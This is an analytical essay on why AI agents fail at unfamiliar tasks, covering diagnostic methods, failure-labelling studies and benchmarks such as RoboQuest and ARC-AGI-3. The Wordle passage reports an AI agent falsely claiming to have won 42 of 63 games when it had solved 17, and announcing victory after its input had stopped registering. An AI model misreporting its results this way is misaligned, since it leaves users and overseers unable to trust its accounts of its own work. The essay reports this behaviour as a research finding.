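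The programmer who blames missing context also has a more basic objection to Howard. If a model can combine any features of any texts in its training, then "inside the distribution" might include every possible recombination of human writing, and it is hard to say what lies outside. People can always decide after a failure that the task was outside the distribution, but this explains nothing unless they can predict the failures beforehand.

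Howard's curve doesn't provide a usable boundary either. Suppose a system has seen 1,000 cases, each described by a number of independent features. A new case has a 999/1,001 (99.8%) chance of falling between the lowest and highest values seen so far on any one feature. Its chance of falling within the range on all d features is (999/1,001)^d, which is 13.5% for 1,000 features and about 0.005% for 5,000. Real features are not independent, so these figures exaggerate how often a new case falls outside the range, but they show why several participants said that almost every real task involves some extrapolation. Models handle many such tasks well, so extrapolation alone can't explain their failures.

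Successes raise a similar difficulty. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who learned in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth called this a dramatic advance in creative problem solving. Howard says mathematicians have told him that models solve such problems by combining closely related things that people had already worked out. He could say the same about Knuth's problem, and it isn't clear what result would prove him wrong.

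This argument is older than the current models. In a 2024 podcast, François Chollet, who designed the ARC visual puzzles, attributed models' low scores to the unfamiliarity of the tasks. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said some of his friends had been sure models could solve the puzzles, until Claude 3 Opus scored 25%. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* describes part of the exchange as "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles. They may have become better at unfamiliar tasks, or years of attention may have made these tasks familiar.

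A better approach is to choose the unfamiliar cases before seeing any results. One participant in the LessWrong thread mentions experiments by Melanie Mitchell and her collaborators, who changed the alphabet in letter-string puzzles. In the normal alphabet, if "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" should become "ijl". If the alphabet instead begins x, l, k, w, b, and "xlk" becomes "xlw", then "lkw" should become "lkb". The rule is the same and the prompt contains the new order, so a model that has learned only the familiar version should do worse. The participant says simple changes like this exposed weaknesses.

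*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) also tests models with natural variations of simple problems. Changing the numbers in a short word problem, for instance, should make little difference to a model that has learned the general method. If a model's answers become unreliable when the numbers change, missing facts are an unlikely cause, because each version supplies the same kind of information.

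Such tests can still give mixed results. Xie and colleagues (2024), whom Sotala quotes, trained models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models became almost perfect on the training puzzles but struggled when the puzzles changed slightly, which suggests memorisation. Yet the same training consistently made them better at puzzles they had not been trained on.

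Howard's broad claim that models can't extrapolate can fairly be called unfalsifiable. That criticism applies much less to the narrower claim that performance will fall after a particular change that leaves the method and difficulty the same. The narrower claim is also more modest, since a model could fail such a test today and pass it after further training.

### No adequate world model

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that predicting text is the wrong basis for an intelligent agent. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He proposes an agent with an explicit world model that uses abstract descriptions, so that the agent can try out several plans before acting on one.

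Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also thinks that language models lack reliable world models, but his remedy is to have systems keep explicit records of objects and their relations and reason about them with symbols, much as ordinary software does. He often points out that a model can recite the rules of chess and still make an illegal move.

Sotala's examples include several failures of this kind. In one of his stories, a character left an object in her jacket pocket and put the jacket in a closet, but later in the scene Claude described her touching the object in her pocket. In the sliding puzzle, the models moved pieces diagonally but correctly identified the moves as illegal when he pointed them out. Supplying the rule again would not have helped, because the models had failed to track the board accurately.

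Howard made a similar complaint in 2023, before he emphasised the training distribution. Willison (2023) quotes him as saying that language models behave like "extremely flexible, fuzzy, compressed search engines" and lack planning. An agent can't plan well if it can't predict what its actions will do, but it could also predict well and not use those predictions to plan.

Yet the best argument against LeCun and Marcus may come from the interview in which Howard dismissed extrapolation. He began training models on general text because he thought that predicting it well would require them to represent the world. Continuing a sentence about a law that the American president vetoed in 1956 requires knowing who the president was. It also helps to know that there are presidents, that leaders belong to groups of people, and that people and objects exist. Howard expected a model to store such knowledge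 as a hierarchy of abstractions, because it could hardly predict the next word well without one.

Scarfe replied that models know things only superficially, through many statistical relationships that happen to generalise extraordinarily well. This is difficult to judge from behaviour, because a model with a patchy representation could make the same illegal move as a model that represents the world accurately but doesn't use what it knows. The grid-world agents that Okcu and colleagues probed often resembled the second kind. According to one theorem, any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, but how far this applies to real agents depends on how well they meet the theorem's conditions.

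The search program that o3 wrote is a small explicit world model, because it has to represent the board, list the legal moves and calculate the position after each one. Its success suggests that Marcus is right about the value of explicit rules, but also that a language model can sometimes write those rules itself. The puzzle made this easy, because the prompt described the whole board and all the legal moves. An agent using unfamiliar accounting software would have to discover how the software behaves before it could write an accurate program to predict it.

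### A difference of degree

Some participants in the LessWrong thread doubt that there is a special failure to explain. In their view, anything more than a table of stored answers extrapolates a little, since even putting a memorised sentence into another tense applies a rule to a new case. One of them says models are still bad at inventing useful mathematics but were much worse three years earlier. Models seem able to extrapolate further than before, though still not as far as some people can.

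People are also poor at going far beyond what they know. Another participant gives the example of a problem whose solution requires five ideas. When only three are known, solving it is extremely hard, because someone has to see that those three are relevant, combine them and invent the other two. Once four are known, only one is missing, and when it appears, three groups may solve the problem at almost the same time. On this account, much of what looks like a leap is a combination of existing ideas with a small addition. Models already know more of these ideas than any person, but they are worse at choosing and combining them, and particularly at inventing the missing one.

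One reader of Sotala's essay tried the sliding puzzle under conditions closer to a model's, writing only text. He moved a piece into an occupied square, forgot that he had already moved another, and at one point confused the current board with the target. After writing out the board several times, he reached a correct 15-move solution and was 80% confident in it. Another reader objected that the first reader could still see the text laid out in rows, while a model receives it as a single sequence. Even with this advantage, he made some of the same errors as the models, though he was better at noticing them.

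The main objection to this view is that people eventually got very far from where they started, inventing writing, science and microchips without anyone supplying new training data from outside. One participant argues that "extrapolation" is the wrong word for this, and that it was more like building. A defender could answer that it took billions of people thousands of years, and that they kept and passed on what they learned, so it would be unfair to expect the same from one model in an afternoon. But this answer relies on people's ability to accumulate knowledge. That brings back the continual-learning explanation, because a difference in memory could produce a very large difference in how far people and agents eventually get.

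It's also hard to tell whether models can extrapolate further or have simply seen more, because developers constantly look for tasks that models can't do and add them to the training. If an agent can close a company's books next year, it might have learned to reason better about unfamiliar rules, or it might have practised on thousands of sets of books. Either would raise its score on the same test, but only better reasoning would help much with a profession that nobody had thought to include in the training.

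### Predictions on which the explanations differ

The explanations overlap, and a single agent could suffer from all of these problems at once. They are still useful because they lead to different expectations about four kinds of experiment:

| Experiment | Missing knowledge | Failed generalisation | No adequate world model | Difference of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the suspected missing information | Most failures disappear | Many failures remain | Failures remain where the agent must predict or keep track of changes | More failures disappear with each generation of models |
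| Let agents explore an invented world | They do badly at first, but well once they know the rules | They do badly even when they know the rules | They can recite the rules but mispredict the results of actions | They manage simple worlds and fail in harder ones |
| Train in one domain and test in another | Little gain, apart from better habits of searching | Gains only on closely similar tasks | Gains where both domains respond to actions in similar ways | Gains that shrink gradually with distance |
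| Add an explicit world model | Helps only if it contains facts the agent lacked | Helps only if the agent can tell how to use it in the new case | Large gains | Some gains, which become smaller as models improve |

Supplying information is the easiest of these experiments to run, and it tests the programmer's argument most directly. The result will depend on what the experimenter supplies. Telling the agent a repair rule gives it a fact, whereas telling it to add up the roofer's three invoices does part of the reasoning for it. It would also help to distinguish facts the agent could have found from facts it couldn't, because if it succeeds after being given a fact it could have found, the problem may only be that it searches badly.

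An agent can't have memorised the answer to a task set in an invented world, but general experience can still help, and a person may recognise a new game's keys and doors more easily than an agent does. The harness can also affect the result. A participant in the LessWrong thread built a small test that gave agents a limited number of steps to learn how some unfamiliar tools changed a pattern. The agents then had to use the tools to produce another pattern. Differences in performance came almost entirely from the harness. The test was private, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agent's failure to learn a new world may partly depend on how well its harness helps it record results and revise its guesses.

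Howard's own work shows that training can transfer. In 2018, his team trained a model on Wikipedia and then briefly on film reviews. After a few more minutes of training, it was better at judging whether a review was positive than specialised systems that other researchers had spent years developing. Howard also found that models trained on two similar tasks almost always did better on both than a model trained on one. These results fit his belief in interpolation, because the tasks were close together. He would find it much harder to explain a large gain in accounting after training only on programming, unless the programming tasks included hidden accounting practice.

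An explicit world model could test what LeCun and Marcus believe, provided the experimenter controls where its rules come from. If a human expert writes them, an improvement could mean that the expert supplied missing knowledge. A fairer comparison gives one agent the rules as plain text and another agent the same rules as a working predictor. If the agent with the predictor does much better, a lack of rules can't explain the difference, because both agents had them. If the agent has to learn the rules by exploring, it could also fail because it explored poorly, so the experimenter needs to check the predictor's accuracy separately from the agent's final score.

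## How to tell missing knowledge from failed generalisation

An agent that wrongly charges the whole roof repair to December enters the same 30,000 in the ledger whether it never had the 2% rule, never opened the manual, or read the rule and misapplied it. To look for the cause, researchers either read the trace or change something and run the task again.

### Labelling traces

Sun and colleagues used language models to label the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI's Codex wrote an analysis card for each run, covering what the task required, what the agent did right and wrong, and how it scored. Codex had to cite a file for every claim. To save money, it read a log of the agent's interactions and not the full transcript. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then sorted the cards:

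| Category | Definition | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The agent lacked knowledge or made something up | 31% (25% domain-knowledge gaps, 6% fabrication) |
| Approach | The agent understood the domain but chose the wrong plan | 47% (30% wrong strategy, 17% incomplete or abandoned work) |
| Execution | The plan was sound but the agent carried it out badly | 22% (10% wrong output format, 8% bugs, 4% trouble with graphical software) |

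Sun and colleagues' figures support the claim that most failures arise before the agent gets to the details of carrying out its plan. They don't support the stronger conclusion, which Sun and colleagues draw, that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. That conclusion rests on combining the understanding and approach categories, which together make up about three-quarters of the failures, but the paper defines an agent in the approach category as one that understood the domain. Knowledge gaps accounted for only 25% of the failures, and a wrong strategy for 30%.

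Even the 25% is doubtful, because GPT-4o identified knowledge gaps using the question "Would a domain expert have avoided this mistake?" A good local accountant would have avoided the wrong repair entry in every version of the example. She knows the rule, remembers it when a roofer's invoice arrives, would look it up if she were unsure, and would add the three invoices together. Answering yes to the question therefore doesn't show what the agent lacked.

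Taken literally, the question also covers most approach errors, since experts don't usually abandon a job halfway. GPT-4o classified only a quarter of the failures as knowledge gaps, so it must have relied on some further judgement that isn't stated in the question. For example, the X-ray run, in which the agent examined only a few of nine images closely, could be a knowledge gap, because a radiologist would have examined them all, or an approach error, because the agent stopped looking.

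People can label failures quite consistently if they take enough trouble. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, collected 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including customer service, cloud-computing incidents and web research. In each run, annotators marked the critical failure, meaning the earliest mistake from which the agent never recovered, and gave it one of nine labels. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs. Their average agreement on Cohen's kappa was 0.89. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

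κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two people who agree on 91% of runs, and would agree on 20% by chance, have a kappa of 0.71 / 0.80 = 0.89.

The work took 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours in total. The annotators had developed the labels while reading runs from the same three sources as the 30 in the agreement test, so people new to the labels might agree less. Even perfect agreement on these labels would not establish why an agent failed. The label "misinterpretation of tool output" covers 21% to 34% of the critical failures, depending on the setting. An agent could misread a ledger report because it has never learned what a column means, or because it knows the meaning but doesn't apply it.

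Language models are much worse at this. Given a run and the list of labels, GPT-5 chose the right label for 31% of the customer-service runs and 36% of the runs from a web-research system. Barke and colleagues then had it write checks for each step, such as whether a number the agent reported matched the number a tool had returned, and showed it which checks had failed. With the best configuration for each setting, accuracy rose to 47% on the customer-service runs and 46% on the web-research runs.

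In the customer-service runs, the most common human label, covering a third of the failures, was that the agent lacked complete information about what the user wanted. In Barke and colleagues' breakdown by category, GPT-5 never identified this failure correctly, whether or not it was given the failed checks. There were only 13 such runs, but they are the closest thing in the data to missing knowledge, so model-written labels could badly understate how often knowledge is missing.

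In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) took successful runs and inserted a fault that made the task fail, such as an ignored instruction or a missing piece of information. They therefore knew the cause of each failure without relying on anyone's opinion. This gave them 303 failed runs with ten types of fault in roughly equal numbers, so a random guess would be right about 10% of the time. GPT-5.1 identified the right type in 18% of the runs, and GPT-4o in 21%. A system that broke each run into structured steps and tested for every type of fault separately reached 46% with GPT-5.1. That figure may overstate its accuracy, because a system can predict several types for one run and is scored as correct if any of them is right.

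GPT-4o also did the sorting for Agents' Last Exam. It may have done better there, because sorting a short card is easier than reading a raw run, but Sun and colleagues describe no check against human labels.

Some of these disagreements are about which mistake to label. In one run that Barke and colleagues discuss, earlier researchers had labelled the agent's failed attempt to read a file through a web browser. The agent got round this by switching tools, and only later, when it invented a file path, could it no longer recover. Bi and colleagues choose the mistake that best explains the bad result, which can come even later.

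The diagnosis can depend on whether an annotator labels the first mistake or the first unrecovered mistake. Suppose the accounting agent assumes in its fifth step that no special rule applies, finds the manual in its twentieth, and then compares each invoice separately with the threshold. Two annotators could read this trace correctly and still disagree, because the first mistake comes from ungathered information and the first unrecovered mistake comes from failed generalisation.

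### Supplying the missing information

A trace can't show what an agent would have done with information it never had, but the supplied-information test can. If p₀ is the success rate without the information and p₁ the success rate with it, the share of failures that the information recovers is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

Suppose an agent books repairs correctly in 20% of runs, and in 60% when the prompt states the repair rule. Then p₀ = 0.2, p₁ = 0.6 and R = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so stating the rule recovers half of the failures. To find the causes of those failures, the experimenter asks the model for the rule in a separate session. Suppose the model states it correctly in three-quarters of the recovered cases. Those cases are 37.5% of all failures, and their cause is unretrieved knowledge, or ungathered information if the rule was also in a file the agent could have opened. The other 12.5%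 are due to missing knowledge, provided the rule was not in such a file.

Half of the failures remain. Some are probably failed generalisation, but in others the agent may have lacked a second fact, mispredicted how the accounting software would respond, or made a typing error.

The formula also assumes that the information never makes a successful run fail. If it fixes 50 of the 80 failed runs out of 100 but makes 10 of the 20 successful ones fail, p₁ is still 0.6 and R is still 0.5, although the information fixed 62.5% of the failures. Agents' results also vary between runs, so the test needs many runs. With 50 runs in each condition, the 95% interval around an R of 0.5 is about 0.28 to 0.65.

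On CL-bench, for example, giving GPT-5.1 the newly invented material raised its success rate from under 1% to 23.7%. R is therefore only about 0.23, partly because the marking is strict.

A more serious problem is that a hint tells the agent what matters as well as what is true. A prompt that states the repair rule also reveals that there is a special rule for repairs and that this task depends on it. An agent that had read the whole manual might still have missed the connection. The test would count this failure as recovered, and so could overstate missing knowledge. Several control conditions help:

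| What the prompt adds | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text of the same length | The agent benefits from a longer or more careful-sounding prompt |
| A reminder that local rules may affect repairs | The agent knew the rule, or could find it, but did not think of it |
| The rule, unmarked, among twenty other local rules | The agent lacked the rule and could see for itself that it applied |
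| The rule alone | The agent lacked the rule, or did not see that it applied |
| The rule with 2% changed to 3%, and a new correct answer | The agent uses the text it is given and not a guess or a memory |

If success is 60% with the rule alone but only 40% when the rule is among twenty others, R falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Up to half of the original recovery then came from showing the agent which rule was relevant. The share may be lower, because a longer list is also more distracting.

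Another difficulty is that useful context rarely contains only facts. Yang and colleagues, who automatically improved the harnesses of small models, define a knowledge failure as lacking the assumptions needed to complete an under-specified task. Their adaptations significantly improved 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task. Of the successful adaptations, 86% added context, the most common strategy, and 81% addressed knowledge failures.

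This supports the missing-knowledge explanation less strongly than it first appears, because 81% addressed failures to follow instructions, a group that must overlap with the first. Yang and colleagues also point out that added context can supply a plan, explain a tool or repeat a constraint. An experimenter would have to add facts and procedures separately to tell which helped.

### Asking the model directly

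Quizzing a model is quick but imperfect. The question "What is the rule for repairs to rented buildings in this country?" contains a cue that a roofer's invoice does not, so a right answer shows only that the model has stored the rule. A wrong answer may be due to the wording, or to the model having less time to reason than it has during the task. The fairest quiz therefore uses several phrasings, allows as much reasoning as the task does, and runs in a separate session so that it doesn't remind the agent of the rule. Including some invented rules would show how often the model makes up a confident answer.

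The quiz must also cover the right fact. In an early example, *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* (Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2025), Claude played the New York Times word game Wordle on a computer. Players guess a five-letter word, and coloured tiles show which letters are correct. Claude knew the rules from its training, yet it solved only 17 of 63 puzzles and falsely claimed to have won 42. In one game, it left the rejected guess WALK on the board and added an M from its next word, producing WALKM. Nothing Claude typed after that registered, but it still announced that it had won.

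A quiz on the rules of Wordle would have missed some of this. Claude sometimes misread the colours of the tiles, and it didn't seem to understand that black letters on a white background meant the game had not accepted a word. The game's instructions don't explain this because people find it obvious. The chatbot version of Claude solved 34 puzzles when Perez-Cruz and Shin explained this in a more detailed prompt and also gave it clean pictures of the board. Because they changed several things at once, we can't tell from the improvement how much the missing fact mattered. OpenAI's o1, a newer model available at the time, could already solve the puzzles reliably when it got accurate feedback.

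### RoboQuest

Much newer models still fail in a similar way when they have to find things out for themselves. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had five of them control a simulated robot, with an arm and a wheeled base, in unfamiliar kitchens. In each of the ten tasks, something the robot needs to know is hidden. An object may be in a closed drawer, a label may be on the underside of a mug, or the robot may have to weigh parcels to find the odd one out. The instructions state the goal but not how to investigate.

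At each step, the model receives three camera images and can move the arm, drive, wait or give up. It can make up to 200 decisions and must press a submit button to mark the task as finished. Each model attempted the same 50 versions of every task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, at 23.2%, compared with 11.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One easy puzzle raises these averages, and without it Astra's falls to 15.1%.

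Liu and colleagues then tested the top three models on eight of the physical skills involved, such as opening a drawer or turning over a cube. This time they supplied the hidden information, either by stating it or by leaving only one possible target in the scene. They also analysed why the full tasks had failed:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tasks completed | 23.2% | 13.8% | 12.2% |
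| Separate skills completed, with information supplied | 80% | 81% | 72% |
| *Share of failures in the full tasks:* | | | |
| Missing evidence | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Wrong decision | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Failed physical action | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Disturbed scene | 13% | 7% | 12% |

The gap between the skill tests and the full tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. In the skill tests, the robot started directly in front of its target and had only one thing to do, whereas a full task needs several skills in a row. If each skill works 80% of the time, independently of the others, a sequence of five will succeed only about 33% of the time, even if the robot knows everything it needs.

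The analysis of failures is more convincing. Liu and colleagues used fixed rules, rather than a language model, to judge the runs from the simulator's record of every movement and image. For each unmet requirement, the rules identified the first error that the robot never corrected. A drawer that stayed shut counted as missing evidence if the robot never tried to open it, and as a failed action if the robot pulled the handle but its grip slipped. The models were also better at some skills in the full tasks than in the separate tests. Astra opened 90% of the drawers and cupboards it tried in the full tasks, compared with 50% in the separate tests, perhaps because it had already got used to the controls. Poor physical skills are therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

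"Missing evidence" here means information the robot could have found but didn't, rather than missing knowledge. In more than a quarter of all failures, an object the task needed stayed inside a drawer, box or other hiding place that the robot never opened. The robot had usually seen the hiding place in five or more images. Sometimes it ran out of decisions before it could look inside, particularly when Sol controlled it, but more often the model stopped or submitted too early. Only 27% of Astra's submissions were correct.

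The "wrong decision" category is closer to failed generalisation. In these cases, the evidence had appeared in the robot's images, but the model acted against it or didn't act on it. But the rules count an object as seen once it occupies 150 pixels in a bright enough image, so some of these errors may be failures of vision. In others, the model may have seen the object and forgotten it.

Liu and colleagues also varied how much was hidden. In four of the tasks, the three models' combined success rate was 19.7% when every object was visible at the start, 9.7% when an object was out of view, and 12.0% when one was under a cover. Nearly all of the additional errors came from missing evidence rather than wrong decisions, so hiding an object mainly made the robot less likely to find it.

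In the task that comes closest to a proper supplied-information test, the robot has to open boxes with unfamiliar mechanisms, such as a lid that twists or a knob that slides. When the instructions named the mechanism, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Sol opened 100%, 90% and 95% of the boxes. When they had to discover it, they opened 70%, 45% and 78% of those they tried. By the formula above, the information recovers 100% of Astra's failures, 82% of Opus's and 77% of Sol's. These figures are rough because the tests with instructions were also shorter and simpler.

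But a high recovered share doesn't mean that the model lacked special knowledge of boxes, because the robot could have learned each mechanism by trying it. The model failed because of how it experiments. This is clearer in another puzzle, where a chain of sliding bolts locks a lid and each bolt may block another. With the bolts in plain view, Astra and Opus 5.5 both solved 94.4% of the comparable puzzles. With the bolts covered, the robot could only pull them and watch what moved. Astra still solved 96.4%, although it needed 120 decisions on average instead of 85, while Opus solved 36.8%.

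Showing Opus the bolts would therefore recover 91% of its failures, yet Astra overcame the same lack of information without help. In 12 of its 26 failed attempts, Opus pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. The comparison with Astra shows that Opus was bad at obtaining the facts it needed, or at learning from what it saw. A supplied-information test on Opus alone would suggest that it was short of facts.

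### Separating exploration from exploitation

Researchers often call searching for information "exploration" and using it "exploitation". Suppose one of four parcels is heavier than the others. The agent weighs parcels A and B against C and D, and the side with A and B goes down. If it then picks A, it has made an exploration error, because it needs another weighing to rule out B. If it weighs A against B, sees A go down and still picks B, it has made an exploitation error. In RoboQuest's version of this task, the models made 71–84% of their wrong choices before the weighings could have identified the right one.

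This method requires an environment where the experimenter can calculate what the agent's observations imply. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a simpler approach. Agents first explore simulated environments without a task, and the experimenters count how many items on a fixed list of important places, objects and states each agent discovers. A single small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempts the tasks with and without each agent's findings. Because the acting model never changes, any difference in its success must come from how well the exploring agents explored.

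Existing models explored poorly. Qwen3-4B found only 28.5% of the items on average, and it found fewer after being trained on tasks. Bad exploration could make the acting model less successful than it was with no exploration. This design could make a strong explorer look useless, because a small acting model may be unable to use good findings. Counting discoveries also gives credit for a thorough search of irrelevant rooms.

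Comparing agents with a simple program is another way to rule out missing knowledge, because the program has no knowledge of the subject. In one task in *Failing to Explore* (2026), the agent has to find the highest point of an unknown landscape by asking for the height at a limited number of positions. An older small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, often settled on the first hill it found and used most of its remaining questions nearby. Simple programs that spread out their early guesses and then concentrated on the best area beat the models on every task, however many questions were allowed.

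In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent repeatedly hands work to one of two other agents, A and B, and has to learn that A is better. The experimenters compared models with a standard rule called upper confidence bound. In its common form, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

average result so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the rule has tried that option. The second term is large for options it has rarely tried. Suppose that after 42 rounds A has succeeded in 70% of 40 attempts and B in one of two. A scores 0.70 + 0.43 = 1.13 and B scores 0.50 + 1.93 = 2.43, so the rule gives B another chance.

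The rule mostly chose A but occasionally tried B. The language models usually settled on one agent within the first few of 50 rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. Specialist knowledge would not have helped them work out which agent was better, so they failed because they drew a firm conclusion from too little evidence.

Agents can also gather too much of the wrong evidence. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory with a fixed budget for measuring candidates, some of them taken from real protein data. Each measurement is noisy, so a high reading may be due to chance, and the agent has to divide its budget between trying new candidates and repeating promising measurements. Three of the five models used most of it on repeats. On the artificial data, another model trusted single readings too readily, and all five ended up with a worse candidate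 than a basic scripted strategy did.

Karim and Keon then gave the agents a list of untried candidates, without saying which were good. The models that had repeated too many measurements now repeated fewer, and two of them made much better final choices on the real protein data. These models seem to have repeated measurements because they couldn't come up with new candidates, which a simple count of exploration errors would not have shown.

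An exploration error can still come from missing knowledge, because the agent may not know where to look. Telling the agent that companies usually keep their accounting rules in a manual, but not where the manual is, would help test this.

### Changing what the agent already knows

The methods so far add information, but experimenters can also remove the clues that let a model use its stored knowledge. PhysGym, a benchmark from 2025, does this with simulated physics experiments. The agent chooses inputs, observes the results and tries to find the equation that connects them. In the most informative version, the prompt describes the physical situation and explains each variable, while in the least informative version the equation is the same but the variables are meaningless symbols.

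Suppose the equation gives the time an object takes to fall from a certain height. If the prompt uses the words "height" and "time", a model can recall from school physics that the time grows with the square root of the height. If the prompt calls them x and y, the model has to discover this, for example by setting x to 1, 4 and 9 and finding that y increases in the ratio 1:2:3. A model that succeeds only when the prompt says "height" and "time" was relying on recall and was not good at working out the relationship from experiments.

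Poor reasoning shouldn't be blamed for the whole drop, though. A physicist would also need more experiments without the names, because the names rule out many equations that make no physical sense. A fairer baseline is a person, or a program that fits equations to data, given the same symbols and the same number of experiments. Karim and Keon similarly scrambled their protein data so that no model could answer from memory.

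Experimenters can also alter a familiar task so that the agent's stored knowledge leads to the wrong answer, as in the letter puzzles with a reordered alphabet. An accounting version could use a country whose treatment of repairs the model has been shown to know, and state in the prompt that a new rule has just replaced the old one. If the agent quotes the new rule but follows the old one, it has the information it needs, and its old knowledge has got in the way of applying it. If the agent never mentions the change, it may have overlooked the sentence or taken it for a mistake, and stating the new rule more prominently would help to tell which.

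The altered task must also be no harder than the original, which is difficult to guarantee. A new threshold can make the arithmetic more awkward, and an unusual rule takes anyone longer to learn. Testing people on both versions gives a rough correction. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 60% and experienced accountants' falls from 90% to 85%, about 5 points of the agent's drop could be due to extra difficulty and the other 25 or so to failed generalisation.

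## Tasks built so that stored knowledge cannot supply the answer

Outsiders can rarely establish what a commercial model knows about accounting or radiology. It is easier to invent a world whose rules nobody could know beforehand. There were no established facts about that world for the training data to leave out, so an agent that fails there must have failed to find the rules, apply them, or remember them for long enough.

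Inventing a task's rules does not control for the expectations and exploration skills an agent brings to it. A person playing an unfamiliar game expects walls to block movement, and a physicist expects an unfamiliar force to weaken with distance. Such expectations save time if they are right but waste it otherwise. An agent may also have learned how to explore new games by practising on thousands of other invented ones.

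### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to learn by pressing keys or clicking on things and seeing what changes. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test, the games require no language or outside knowledge, only basic notions that people share.

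In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) counted 320 rules that a player needs to finish the 25 public games, or about 13 per game. In BP35, for instance, clicking a green support removes it, and when gravity points up, the player rises into any clear space above. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 games hidden, using 55 for its own tests of commercial models and 55 for a competition.

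ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two people have finished each one. Most people who try a game may still fail to finish it. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, nine of the 13 people who tried the game tu93 completed it, but only five of the 14 who tried wa30 did.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The human baseline h for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a larger number of actions, a, scores

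(h / a)².

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Later levels count for more (*Schema*, 2026). Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason at any length without losing credit.

The formula makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent could finish every level and still score 1% because it needed ten times as many actions as people did. Counting actions is still a reasonable way to measure how much experience a player needs, so the forum user momom2 goes too far in complaining that ARC Prize designed the metric to guarantee high human scores and punish anything below them. But the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it represents a successful player rather than an average one. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

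### From 0.5% to 62.7%, or to 99.9%

The best score in the first version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In an April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All of these results are for hidden games, with ARC Prize's own plain harness.

On the same day, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for Astra, using a different harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, these preserve its private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

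OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out much of the game again at each move. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

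OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its model deserved a higher score, and it changed both settings together. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger difference:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
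| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, it put more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness kept.

The Provider Adapter harness gives the agent no facts about the game and only lets it keep what it has already worked out. Yet at maximum effort, the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 out of 100, recovering 96% of the lost credit. Most of Astra's remaining failures in these games were therefore due to lost memory, which supports the view that agents fail because they don't retain what they learn. The model is still partly responsible, because it could have written better notes. ARC Prize agrees, and believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed in the Standard harness.

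The right figure for comparing models is 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

Outside developers report similar jumps. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness. Other agents, some of which write executable models of the games, have also completed every public level. But outsiders can generally test only on the public games, and ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on those games as a measure of progress because developers can tune their systems to them.

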